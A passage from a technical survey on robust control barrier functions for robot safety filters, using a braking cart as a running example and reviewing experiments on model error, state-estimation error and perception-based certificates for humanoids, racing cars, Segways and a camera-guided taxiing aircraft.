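Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the bound r only has to hold along the motion the robot actually makes, rather than at every possible state and command. This helps because errors are often largest in conditions the robot never meets. But it also creates a circular problem, because r affects the controller, the controller affects the motion, and the motion determines how large the error gets. An r measured under one controller may therefore be too small for the next. The section on distribution shift discusses this problem and statistical estimates of r.

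For the cart, the error appears only in the equation for speed. The real acceleration is 0.75u where the model has u, so the error is −0.25u, which reaches 1 m/s² at full braking. With r = 1 m/s² and h = d − v²/(2a), the slope of h with respect to speed is −v/a, and the filter's rule becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1) − r.

This rule fails close to the boundary. At h = 0 it calls for u ≤ −5 m/s², and the brakes accept commands only down to −4. The old h is no longer a control barrier function once the margin is included, so the engineer has to change h as well as the inequality. Using the deceleration that is certain to be available, a − r, gives

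h = d − v²/(2(a − r)) = d − v²/6,

and the robust condition turns into u ≤ (a − r)γh/v − a. Full braking now satisfies it at every moving state with h ≥ 0. With γ = 2 per second, a speed of 2 m/s and a performance controller that proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², the two filters send these commands:

| Distance d (m) | Command without margin (m/s²) | Command with margin r = 1 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
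| 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1.0 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.67 | −3.3 | −4 |
| 0.5 | −4 | outside the safe set |

The cart with the margin starts braking earlier and reaches full braking at 0.67 m, where its worn brakes can just stop it.

### The cost of a large margin

An engineer who does not know how worn the brakes are may prefer a large r. With r = 3 m/s², the certified stopping distance from 2 m/s grows to 2 m, and a cart 1 m from the wall can travel at no more than 1.4 m/s, compared with 2.8 m/s without a margin. With r = 4 m/s², the margin allows for brakes that do nothing, so the cart is certified safe only when it stands still, whatever its distance from the wall.

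A margin can also be too conservative because it covers errors that cannot occur. The cart example used the fact that the error affects only the speed equation. The general formula, with ‖∇h‖r, allows for an error of size r in any direction, including one that moves the cart towards the wall at 1 m/s while its speed is zero. At zero speed ‖∇h‖ is 1, so the condition reduces to γh ≥ r, or h ≥ 0.5 m. A stationary cart 30 cm from the wall would fail this condition whatever the command, because at zero speed the command has no effect on ḣ. Bounding the error in each equation of motion separately avoids this problem.

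Experiments on real robots show a similar trade-off. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) compares barrier filters with and without a margin on the Robotarium, a shared laboratory of small wheeled robots. The disturbances came from network delay, wheel slip and an imperfect model, and a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction) estimated their size from data. With the margin, the robots never violated a constraint but completed their manoeuvre only 42 times, compared with 82 times without it.

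### What holds when the margin is too small

The guarantee does not vanish as soon as the error exceeds r. Let s be the part of the error that the margin leaves uncovered, and G the largest value of ‖∇h‖ in the region. The true motion then satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh − Gs, and solving this inequality gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) − (Gs/γ)(1 − e^(−γt)).

The robot may leave the safe set, but h never falls below −Gs/γ. This property is called input-to-state safety. The robot stays in a larger set, which grows with the disturbance and shrinks to the safe set as the disturbance goes to zero. If the engineer knows s, they can keep the robot in the original safe set by moving the boundary inwards by Gs/γ and applying the ordinary barrier condition to the smaller set. For example, if the robot may stray 2 cm past the boundary, they can place the boundary 2 cm in front of the obstacle.

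The larger set is useful only if it excludes the harm, and for the original cart it extends into the wall. The bound also requires the ordinary barrier condition to hold for the model in the added strip, where h is slightly negative. The original cart cannot meet the condition there because doing so would require braking harder than 4 m/s². Its overrun must be calculated directly as v²/6 − v²/8 = v²/24, which is 0.17 m at 2 m/s and 4.2 m at 10 m/s. A fixed stand-off chosen in slow tests would therefore be far too short at high speed.

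Stability weakens in a similar way. A continuous controller cannot satisfy the robust Lyapunov condition all the way to the goal, so the condition cannot guarantee that such a controller will bring the robot exactly there despite the error. For V = ‖x‖², with the goal at x = 0, dividing the condition by 2‖x‖ shows that the modelled motion must approach the goal at a speed of at least r from every side, however close the robot is. Approach velocities from opposite sides point in opposite directions, so they cannot both change continuously to the same velocity at the goal.

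Without the margin, V̇ ≤ −cV + 2‖x‖r, which is negative wherever ‖x‖ is larger than 2r/c. The robot therefore converges to a ball of radius 2r/c around the goal and may stay anywhere inside it. Eduardo Sontag introduced this property, called input-to-state stability, in 1989. For example, a drone's controller might make its distance from the hover point shrink at a rate of 1 per second, so that c = 2. A steady draught that pushes the drone at 0.1 m/s then leaves it hovering 0.1 m downwind of its target, at the edge of the ball.

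For a robot that follows a moving reference, a contraction metric gives a tube around the planned path. Dawson and colleagues note that a bounded disturbance produces a bounded tracking error, proportional to its size. If the metric makes gaps shrink at a rate λ with overshoot constant R, the disturbance widens them while the controller closes them, and the two effects balance at a distance of at most

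R r/λ.

With R = 2, λ = 1 per second and r = 0.1 m/s, the robot stays within 0.2 m of its reference once any initial error has decayed. A planner can then keep the reference at least 0.2 m farther from every obstacle. This separates planning from model error, but the margin allows for the worst disturbance along the whole path, even where the air is still.

### Errors in parameters and errors in structure

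A wrong mass or friction coefficient does not change the form of the equations. If a load makes the cart 20% heavier than in the model, the same force produces an acceleration of u/1.2, and the error is −u/6. The error is zero when the cart coasts and 0.67 m/s² at full braking. A single r can cover this error because the commands have limits, but r must be large enough for the hardest braking, which makes the filter more conservative than necessary during gentle driving.

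Dawson and colleagues describe robust certificates that handle such errors with less computation when the unknown quantity enters the model linearly, as many physical parameters do. The barrier condition is then linear in that quantity, so if it holds at both ends of a range, it holds in between. For brakes that deliver between 75% and 100% of each command, the filter would check the condition at both values. The limit comes from the 75% value when the cart brakes and from the 100% value when it accelerates.

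Structural errors are harder because the model leaves out something that affects the motion. In a robot arm with flexible joints, the motor turns first and the link follows as the joint winds up like a spring. If the state x contains only the link angles and speeds, two arms with the same x and the same command can move differently, depending on how far each joint is wound. A bound r still works if the winding stays within known limits for every motion the controller commands. But a controller that pushes at the joint's natural frequency can build up oscillations much larger than any seen in gentle tests.

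A tether exerts no force while it is slack, then a large one when it goes taut. A single r that covers both cases has to be as large as the full pull, even when the robot is far from the end of the tether. A hard impact changes the robot's velocity almost instantly, so the error in acceleration is briefly too large for any practical r to cover. Engineers usually model an impact as a separate jump in the state and require that h is still non-negative afterwards.

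In one set of simulations, a structural error in the model made a safety filter harmful. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on a simulated racing car with the dimensions and parameters of a small-scale racing platform. The car drove through 200 cluttered track layouts at each of two speeds. One filter used a hand-written barrier function for a kinematic model, in which the wheels roll exactly where they point, but the simulated car had tyres that slip and motors that lag.

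At 3.5 m/s, the planner collided or left the track on one layout without a filter and on 58 with the kinematic filter. At 4.0 m/s, the counts were 12 and 70. Vamsi and colleagues say the kinematic filter failed because its certificate applied to dynamics that the car did not have. Their own filter, which used a learned model of the slipping car, had no unsafe runs at either speed with the same planner.

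The learned filter also failed, at 6 m/s. At that speed the front tyres reach the limit of their grip, and the slope of the wall's barrier function with respect to steering changes sign. The filter then steered into the wall. A robustness margin cannot help when an error reverses the direction of the correction, because it relies on the controller having that direction right. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that driving at the limit of grip needs a controller that plans several steps ahead.

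### A humanoid controlled through a simplified model

Legged robots almost always move differently from the model behind their certificate, because engineers choose to certify a simplified one. A full model of a humanoid includes the torque at every joint and the force under each foot. A reduced-order model includes only the variables needed for the safety condition and treats everything else as disturbance.

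Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, apply this to TOCABI, a humanoid about 1.8 m tall with 33 joints. Their filter works on joint angles q and uses the simplest possible model, in which every joint moves at exactly the commanded velocity w. The true motion is

q̇ = w + d,

where d contains everything that the model omits: the inertia of the limbs, wrong masses, outside pushes and the delay before the joints follow their commands. A lower-level controller, running at 2,000 updates per second, turns the filtered velocities into torques and keeps the forces at the feet within limits that prevent slipping and tipping.

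The filter's barrier condition includes a margin of a slightly different shape:

∇h·w ≥ −γh + ‖∇h‖²/k,

where k is a constant that the engineer chooses, and a smaller k gives a larger margin. Comparing this with the robust condition shows that it fully covers any d up to ‖∇h‖/k. For a joint limit, ‖∇h‖ is 1, so k = 10 covers a velocity error of 0.1 radians per second and k = 50 covers only 0.02. If the error can reach a larger value D, completing the square shows that h may fall to −kD²/(4γ). This is input-to-state safety again, with a set that k makes larger or smaller.

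In simulation, the team increased the mass of every link by 20% and left the controller's model unchanged. The reference motion moved the robot's hands in circles that passed through its own torso. With no filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso. The team then ran several filters with γ from 1 to 50 per second and counted how many of the reference motion's collisions remained.

An ordinary barrier filter on joint velocity left about half of the collisions, whatever the value of γ, and a filter that applied the barrier condition to joint accelerations also left about half on average. The filter with the margin, at k = 10, left none for γ up to 30 per second. At 35 and above, the velocity commands began to jitter near the boundary and collisions returned. This is an example of the circular problem described earlier, because a more abrupt filter makes the joints follow their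 commands less accurately, which increases the error that the margin has to cover. At k = 20 and k = 30, where the margin is smaller, more collisions remained.

The result is good evidence that the margin matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the extra mass. All the filters ran on the heavier robot, and even a robot whose masses match the model does not follow velocity commands perfectly.

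The tests on the real robot included an unplanned model error. TOCABI weighed 102 kg on a scale, but its model had a mass of 96 kg. A person wearing trackers steered the robot's hand towards a box on a table, and the filter had to keep the hand away. With k = 30, the barrier function stayed non-negative in all four approaches. With k = 50, it became negative in all three, so the certificate failed, and the sphere that represented the hand went up to 8 cm into the sphere that represented the box. The box's sphere had a radius of 11.5 cm, but the corners of the box are only about 7.7 cm from its centre, so the hand may have stayed farther from the box than the 8 cm suggests.

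Lee and colleagues set k with a published tuning rule rather than calculating it from a measured bound on d. The rule starts with small values of γ and k and raises them until the robot performs well enough. The right value also varied with the task, since k = 30 was enough for the box but left collisions in the simulated hand motion. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the disturbance staying within what the margin covers, and the evidence that it does comes from the trials themselves. The bound on d also requires the robot to stay standing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that uneven ground or unexpected friction could still make it fall, and a falling robot does not usefully follow its joint references.

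### Lower friction than in training

Vamsi and colleagues also tested their learned racing filter when only a parameter of the model was wrong. The model of the car's motion, the nominal controller and the barrier function all came from simulations with a tyre friction coefficient of 1.0. To train the barrier network, the team simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres, such as braking and swerving, from each state and labelled the state safe if at least one of them avoided the obstacle. Like the cart's h, the barrier function accounts for the distance the vehicle needs to stop or turn, which depends on friction.

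The team then lowered the friction of the simulated road without retraining anything and ran the car at 4.0 m/s on 16 layouts not used for tuning.

| Friction | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached the goal, planner alone | Reached the goal, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filter helped at both friction levels, and the car also reached its goal more often with it. A margin that the team had built in for another purpose may partly explain this. The filter limits the predicted sideways acceleration to 80% of what the tyres can supply at full friction. If that limit stayed the same in these tests, it left some grip in reserve at a friction of 0.85 but was higher than the tyres could deliver at 0.70.

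Sixteen layouts are too few for firm conclusions. Even with no unsafe runs in 16, the true rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. At a friction of 0.70, the planner alone had 7 unsafe runs and the planner with the filter had 1, a difference with a p-value of 0.07. The team used a paired test in its main experiment. If it did so here too, a p-value of 0.07 implies that the one unsafe run with the filter was on a layout that the planner alone had completed safely, so the filter prevented seven failures and caused one.

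These runs also had no robust guarantee. The filter's optimization program can relax the barrier condition at a penalty, so that it always has a solution. It did this on 0.16% of time steps with matched friction, 1.4% at a friction of 0.85, and 1.0% at 0.70. At the two lower frictions, the car therefore received between six and nine commands that broke the barrier condition in a run of about 600 steps. The filter had some margin because it required the learned h to stay above 0.2 instead of 0, but the team chose that value to remove labelling errors at the original friction, and no calculation shows how much loss of grip it covers.

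### Learning the error

If the error follows a pattern, a robot can learn it from data and correct for it. Residual learning keeps the nominal model and trains a second model, ε̂, to predict the difference between the modelled motion and the measured one. The filter then uses f̂ + ε̂. Some researchers learn only the error's effect on ḣ, which is all the barrier condition needs. That effect is a single number for each state and command, however many variables the robot has. Dawson and colleagues describe a simulated walking robot with 14 state variables whose controller adapted this way after the masses and inertias of all its links changed.

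The learned correction has an error of its own, and the same argument applies to it. The condition becomes

∇h·(f̂ + ε̂) ≥ −γh + ‖∇h‖r′,

where r′ is a bound on ‖ε − ε̂‖. If learning works, r′ is much smaller than r, so the robot can move faster and closer to obstacles. It is not zero, however. Suppose the cart learns from its own braking that it slows at 3.2 m/s², while the true value is 3.0. The corrected certificate puts the stopping distance from 2 m/s at 0.625 m, and the cart needs 0.667 m. Learning has cut the overrun from 17 cm to 4 cm, and the cart still hits the wall. A remaining margin of 0.2 m/s² would prevent it. The data are also likely to be thinnest where the correction matters most, since a cart seldom brakes at full force in normal use.

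In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026) raise a practical objection to residual learning. For a robot arm, the training target is the measured acceleration minus the modelled one, but most arms measure only position, and calculating acceleration from position greatly amplifies noise. At 1,000 measurements per second, position errors of a thousandth of a millimetre can produce an acceleration error of up to 4 m/s², as much as the cart's full braking. Smoothing reduces the noise but delays the estimate.

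Liu and colleagues instead use a disturbance observer, a small simulation that runs alongside the robot. It predicts the position from the nominal model and an estimated disturbance, compares the prediction with the measurement, and adjusts the estimate until the two agree. This correction eventually cancels out a constant disturbance, such as an unmodelled payload in a fixed position. If the disturbance keeps changing, the estimate always lags slightly behind it. If the disturbance changes at a rate of at most l, and ω is the speed at which the observer corrects itself, the remaining error settles to at most 3l/ω. For l = 10 m/s² per second and ω = 100 per second, that is 0.3 m/s². The method needs a bound on how quickly the disturbance changes instead of a bound on its size, and somebody still has to supply it. When a person bumps the arm, the force rises almost at once, so l is very large.

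Leaving this bound out has a measurable effect. *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025) compares two observer-based barrier filters under different payloads. Both kept the robot's behaviour much the same whatever it carried, which the ordinary filter did not. But when the filters used the estimated disturbance without allowing for its error, h fell to −0.597 mm with one observer and −0.366 mm with the other. Adding a bound based on the largest rates of change kept h positive. Violations of half a millimetre are harmless for most tasks, but they show that a robot can slightly cross the boundary when its filter uses a good estimate without a bound.

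On a seven-joint Franka Research 3 arm, Liu and colleagues set the bound l from measurements while the arm moves. At every step they subtract the modelled acceleration from the measured one, calculate how quickly the difference is changing, and take l as a high percentile of the recent rates. They use this noisy difference rather than the observer's estimate because the observer smooths out fast changes, which would make l too small. The bound is small when the arm moves freely and grows when something disturbs it. The filter runs at 1,000 updates per second, with tracking errors on the order of millimetres.

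The robust proof gives a deterministic guarantee only if l is a fixed bound that the disturbance never exceeds. If l is the 95th percentile of measured errors, about one value in twenty exceeds it, or 50 per second at this update rate. A brief excess may not cause a collision, but it violates the proof's assumption, so Liu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee probabilistic. Learned corrections and observers also both depend on measured positions, so a sensor error enters the estimate as if it were a force on the robot.

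## When the robot does not know its own state

The barrier condition is an inequality that must hold at the robot's true state, but a safety filter has only an estimate of that state, written x̂. Software computes the estimate from wheel encoders, cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). If the estimate is wrong, the filter can satisfy the inequality at x̂ while the robot is already outside its safe set.

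Suppose the cart's brakes match the model again, but its measured distance is 0.1 m too long and its measured speed is 0.1 m/s too low. When the readings are 0.5 m and 2 m/s, the filter calculates h = 0 and commands full braking, which would be just enough if the readings were correct. The cart is actually 0.4 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s, so the true h is −0.15 m and the cart hits the wall at 1.1 m/s. Stopping from 2.1 m/s takes 2.1²/8 = 0.55 m, so when the measured speed is 2 m/s, full braking has to start at a measured distance of at least 0.65 m.

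If both errors were reversed, the cart would stop 15 cm short of the wall. Errors are dangerous when they place the estimate deeper inside the safe set than the robot actually is. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) constructs this case for a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot, and describes the result as "a false sense of safety".

The robustness margin from the previous section covers errors in the equations of motion when the state is known. In this section, the equations are correct, but the filter evaluates them at the wrong state.

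### The measurement-robust barrier condition

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) shows how much stricter the safety filter's condition must be to allow for error in the state estimate. The estimate is x̂ = x + e, where x is the true state and e is an unknown error of size at most ε(y) for sensor reading y. The bound can vary with the reading, so a dark image may have a larger one than a bright image.

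Collect the terms of the barrier condition in one function:

c(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + γh(x).

The robot is safe if c(x, u) ≥ 0 at the true state, but the filter can calculate c only at x̂. Lipschitz constants limit how far apart the two values can be. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be Lipschitz constants of ∇h·f, γh and ∇h·g. The states x and x̂ are at most ε apart, so the first term of c differs between them by at most L₁ε and the last by at most L₂ε. The middle term contains the command as a factor, so it differs by at most L₃ε‖u‖. Adding these up gives

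c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(y)(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖).

The filter knows everything on the right. If it keeps the right side non-negative, the left side is non-negative too. This gives the measurement-robust barrier condition:

∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) ≥ −γh(x̂) + ε(y)(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖).

If a Lipschitz controller satisfies this condition for every reading the robot can receive while inside the safe set, the true state stays in that set. When ε = 0, the condition is the ordinary barrier condition.

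Unlike the margin for model error, this penalty grows with the size of the command. The effect of a command on h depends on the state, so when the state is uncertain, a stronger command has a more uncertain effect. This can be a problem because avoiding a collision often takes a strong command. The term ‖u‖ also makes the constraint nonlinear, so the quadratic program becomes a second-order cone program, which is still convex and can be solved with standard solvers.

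For the cart at speeds up to 3 m/s, with a = 4 m/s² and γ = 2 per second, the constants are L₁ = 1, L₂ = 2.5 and L₃ = 0.25. Errors of 0.1 m in distance and 0.1 m/s in speed give a combined error size of ε = 0.14. At a measured speed of 2 m/s, the condition then requires a measured distance of at least 0.82 m, 17 cm more than the cart needs. The extra distance comes from the Lipschitz constants, which combine the steepest slope of each term with the worst direction of the error.

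For a system this simple, the engineer can use a tighter filter by applying the original rule to the worst state that fits the readings, with the distance 0.1 m shorter and the speed 0.1 m/s higher than measured. This is safe for any errors within those limits because it never overestimates the margin or underestimates the speed. The table compares the commands at a measured speed of 2 m/s when the performance controller proposes accelerating at 1 m/s².

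| Measured distance (m) | No allowance for error (m/s²) | Rule at the worst state (m/s²) | Measurement-robust condition (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| 1.0 | −2 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| 0.82 | −2.7 | −3.4 | −4 |
| 0.65 | −3.4 | −4 | no allowed command |
| 0.5 | −4 | outside the safe set | no allowed command |

### How large an error the filter can tolerate

The last column shows that the condition can become impossible to satisfy. Dean and colleagues calculate when this happens for a robot whose commands have no limit. A command of size s, in the direction that raises h fastest, adds s‖∇h·g‖ to the left side of the condition and sεL₃ to the penalty. If ‖∇h·g‖ is larger than εL₃, a large enough command always satisfies the condition. Otherwise every command costs at least as much as it gains, so the best choice is u = 0, and the robot's own drift has to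 be safe enough. A safe command therefore exists if

ε < max{ ‖∇h·g‖/L₃, (∇h·f + γh)/(L₁ + L₂) },

with everything evaluated at x̂. A designer knows which true states the safe set contains, but not which estimates the sensor will produce there. For a bound in terms of the true state, Dean and colleagues halve both quantities, because ∇h·g and the other terms can themselves change by up to their Lipschitz constant times ε between x and x̂.

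This result turns the certificate into a sensor specification by giving the accuracy required at each state. But the assumption of unlimited commands makes the specification too loose. For the cart at a measured 2 m/s, the first quantity is (v/a)/(1/a) = 2, so the formula would allow a speed error of nearly 2 m/s. With brakes limited to 4 m/s² and a measured distance of 1 m, the condition has a solution only for ε up to 0.22.

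### A simulated Segway with a learned camera model

Dean and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated Segway whose safe set limits its pitch angle and how fast that angle changes. In the first test, they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle. The Segway left its safe set under an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside under the measurement-robust filter.

In the second test, a learned model estimated the Segway's position and pitch angle 15 times per second from the images of a fixed virtual camera. The training data were 800 images on a grid of positions and angles, and their labels had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The team assumed an error bound of 0.2. Again, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, and the measurement-robust filter kept it inside.

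The largest estimation error was 0.183 in the run with the ordinary filter and 0.201 in the run with the robust one. The error in the robust run slightly exceeded the bound that the guarantee assumes, so the theorem does not cover that run. The robot stayed safe anyway, which is unsurprising because the condition is built from worst cases.

The Lipschitz constants were also estimates. The team evaluated each function on a grid around the upright position and took the steepest slope between neighbouring points. This slope can underestimate the true Lipschitz constant but never exceed it, and the theorem needs an upper bound. The theorem also needs a Lipschitz controller, a property Dean and colleagues prove only for a relaxed version of their filter, which may violate the safety constraint at a penalty. The test shows that the penalty helps in two scenarios with plausible constants, but it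 does not prove the theorem's premises.

### Why a small average error is not enough

The team chose the settings of the learned model to minimise its average error on held-out images, as is normal in machine learning. But the theorem requires a bound on the error at every state in the safe set, which a low average does not provide.

Suppose a network estimates the cart's distance to the wall with an average error of 2 cm on 1,000 test images. That average could mean an error of 2 cm on every image, which a small margin covers, or no error on 980 images and an error of 1 m on the other 20. Consecutive images look alike, so those 20 could easily come from one stretch of the approach, perhaps where sunlight falls on the floor. At 2 m/s and 15 images per second, the cart could travel 2.7 m over those 20 images while overestimating its distance to the wall by 1 m.

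Dean and colleagues connect the required bound to the training data through a simple model of the error:

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lρ + σ/√n(x).

Here n(x) is the number of training examples within a distance ρ of the state x. The first term allows for the difference between x and those neighbours, and L measures how quickly that difference matters. The second allows for noise in the labels, which averages out as n(x) grows. If ε̄(x) is the largest error that the filter tolerates at x, the data are dense enough when

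n(x) > (σ/(ε̄(x) − Lρ))²

at every state in the safe set. With σ = 0.5 and Lρ = 0.05, a tolerance of 0.1 requires more than 100 examples near x, and a tolerance of 0.075 requires more than 400. If the tolerance is 0.05 or less, no number of examples is enough at that radius, and the engineer has to use a smaller ρ, which leaves fewer examples inside it. Training data should therefore be most plentiful where the certificate has least room for error, rather than where the robot spends most of its time. As with the verification grids described earlier, filling the safe set to a given density takes exponentially more examples as the number of state variables grows.

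The error model comes from a method that averages the labels of nearby training images. Dean and colleagues show that its error bound holds with high probability at any one fixed reading, but warn that extending it to a whole region is not simple. For a deep network, the bound is an assumption. Conformal prediction, covered in the section on distribution shift, is another way to get a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

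Two further assumptions concern the sensor. The first is that each reading determines the state completely, which a single photograph cannot do if the state includes speed. The second is that the reading depends only on the state, so the same state always produces the same reading. A fixed virtual camera with constant lighting meets this second requirement, but if a robot works both in the morning and at dusk, its camera images also change with the light.

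### Tests on real robots

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first hardware test of the method. The researchers drove a Segway towards a line it was not allowed to cross, using an onboard stereo camera to estimate the Segway's state.

The method must also ensure that a safe command exists, which is hard for a balancing robot because the robot has to lean back before it can slow down. It does this with a backup controller, a simple one known to hold the robot inside a small safe region. The program simulates this controller from the current state for a fixed time and accepts the state if the simulated motion stays in the safe set and ends in the small region. For the cart, the backup controller is full braking. The filter then applies the barrier condition at a series of points along the simulated motion, each with its own penalty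 for measurement error.

In simulation, Cosner and colleagues set a desired speed of 1 m/s and gave the controller a position 0.4 m short of the true one. Without the penalty, the Segway left the safe set after 3 seconds, but adding the penalty kept it inside. They report that the hardware experiments also supported the guarantee. The guarantee assumes that at every state in the set, some command satisfies all the tightened constraints, which becomes harder as ε grows.

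Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, use a condition that does not need the constants L₁, L₂ and L₃. Write k for the controller. At the true state x the right command would be k(x), but the robot applies k(x̂). The sensing error therefore acts like an error in the command, of size at most σ, where σ is the largest change in the command that an error of the given size can cause. The filter demands extra slack at every state:

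∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −γh + γ₁‖∇h·g‖ + γ₂²‖∇h·g‖²,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants to choose. The wrong command lowers ḣ by at most σ‖∇h·g‖. If γ₁ ≥ σ, the slack covers this completely and the robot stays in its safe set. If γ₁ is smaller, completing the square shows that h can fall to

−(σ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂²γ).

For σ = 1, γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 1 and γ = 2, this is −0.02. The robot is therefore input-to-state safe, with a slightly enlarged set.

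But σ depends on the filter, so changing γ₁ or γ₂ also changes σ. The cart's limit, u ≤ a(γh/v − 1), changes by aγ/v for each metre of error in distance, so an error of 0.1 m shifts the command by 0.4 m/s² at 2 m/s and by 1.6 m/s² at 0.5 m/s. In the simulations in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, large fixed constants preserved the safe set for errors up to a critical size, but they made the robot very cautious when the actual error was much smaller.

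Daş and colleagues therefore choose γ₁ and γ₂ while the robot moves. Their program samples states around the estimate, computes the filter's command at each, and picks the constants that make the enlarged set as small as possible. The largest change in the command among the samples may be smaller than the true maximum, as with the Lipschitz estimates for the Segway, so the result only approximates the proved condition.

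Daş and colleagues tested the filter outdoors on a tracked robot that located itself by visual-inertial odometry, which adds up small movements detected by a camera and motion sensors. The errors add up too, so the uncertainty grows until a position fix, such as one from GPS, reduces it. A single ε chosen at the start of a run would eventually be too small. The team reports that the filter performed better overall in these trials than earlier robust formulations.

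### Perception contracts

For a camera, the size of the error depends on the surroundings as well as the state. A perception contract accounts for both. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract M by two requirements. First, within some part of the environment, M must give a set of possible outputs for each state that contains whatever the real vision system produces. Second, when M replaces the vision system in the control loop, the robot must be unable to leave its safe set, whichever of the possible outputs occurs.

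For the cart, a contract might state that in a lit corridor the measured distance is within 0.1 m of the truth and the measured speed within 0.1 m/s. The second requirement is then purely mathematical, with no images involved, and the rule at the worst state satisfies it. The first depends on a neural network and the appearance of every lit corridor. Nobody has equations for that, so engineers test it on recorded data, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* acknowledges that this part of the argument is empirical.

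The division is still useful because it tells testers what to look for. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a sequence of gates, with six and twelve state variables. Its algorithm uses the data and the safety requirement to adjust the contract and find the conditions under which the manoeuvre is safe. It also identified conditions that might make the landing unsafe, such as a low sun. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses this by learning a set of possible true states for each output of the vision system. A filter can use this set directly, because at run time it has the output and needs the robot's possible states.

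### An aircraft that taxis by camera

The most studied example of such a loop is TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. From a wing-mounted camera's image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A hand-coded controller turns these two estimates into a steering command.

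*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes tests of the complete loop in a flight simulator. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. A program chose the starting position and other conditions, and each run lasted 30 simulated seconds. Tests of the complete loop measure how estimation errors affect the aircraft's path, which is what matters for safety. The controller may correct one wrong estimate at the next image, but a small error that is always in the same direction can steadily push the aircraft off the line. The tests cover only the conditions that the program tried.

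Other work replaces the network with a simpler description so that a verifier can examine every possible sequence of estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the outputs into a small number of ranges and models the aircraft as a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the current range and a set of probabilities. It then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the safe region. This result can be no more accurate than the probabilities assigned to each wrong estimate, which have to come from test images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead derives the conditions that the network's outputs would have to satisfy for the rest of the system to be safe.

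The ranges can hide a violation. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses five ranges of distance, each 3.2 m wide, and three ranges of angle. The middle distance range extends 1.6 m to each side of the centreline, so an aircraft 1.55 m off the line is in the best range but still breaks Boeing's 1.5 m requirement. The error state begins 8 m from the line, so a proof that the aircraft never reaches it would be much weaker than a proof that the aircraft meets Boeing's requirement.

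### Certificates defined on lidar or images

A robot in an unfamiliar building has no map from which to calculate its distance to every obstacle. It can instead use a barrier function h(x, o) that takes the sensor observation o as an input. A neural network trained on many observations supplies a certificate for whatever the robot currently detects. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) tested a filter based on such a function on a real robot. In a hallway full of obstacles, the robot received a constant command to accelerate forwards, and the filter steered it around the obstacles and stopped it in front of the last one. In a forest, an operator deliberately drove it towards trees, and the robot avoided them.

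The mathematics has an extra term, however. As the robot moves, its observation changes too, so the barrier condition becomes

∇ₓh·ẋ + ∇ₒh·ȯ ≥ −γh,

where ȯ is the rate of change of the observation. To enforce this, the filter has to predict the next lidar scan or image. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that a sensor model can do only part of this. It can predict how obstacles already in the scan will shift as the robot moves, but not what will come into range. New obstacles are the ones that matter most for safety.

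Derajić avoids the prediction by keeping the observation fixed until the next one arrives. In a static environment the old scan still describes the obstacles correctly, and the ordinary barrier condition applies. The difficulty arises when a new observation replaces the old one, because the barrier function changes in a single step and the robot must already be inside the new safe set. Satisfying the old condition does not ensure that it is.

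Suppose new obstacles can appear only at the edge of the scan, which reaches ρ metres from the robot. If the robot moves at up to v_max and scans every Δt seconds, a new obstacle is at least ρ − v_max Δt away when it first appears in a scan. This must exceed the distance the robot needs to avoid the obstacle. In Derajić's ground-robot simulation, the scan reached 3 m, the robot moved at 1 m/s, and scans were 0.05 s apart, so a new obstacle would first appear at least 2.95 m away. The simulated robot could not stop, and it needed about 2 m to turn away from a flat wall. Turning away from an inside corner takes more room and could use up the remaining metre.

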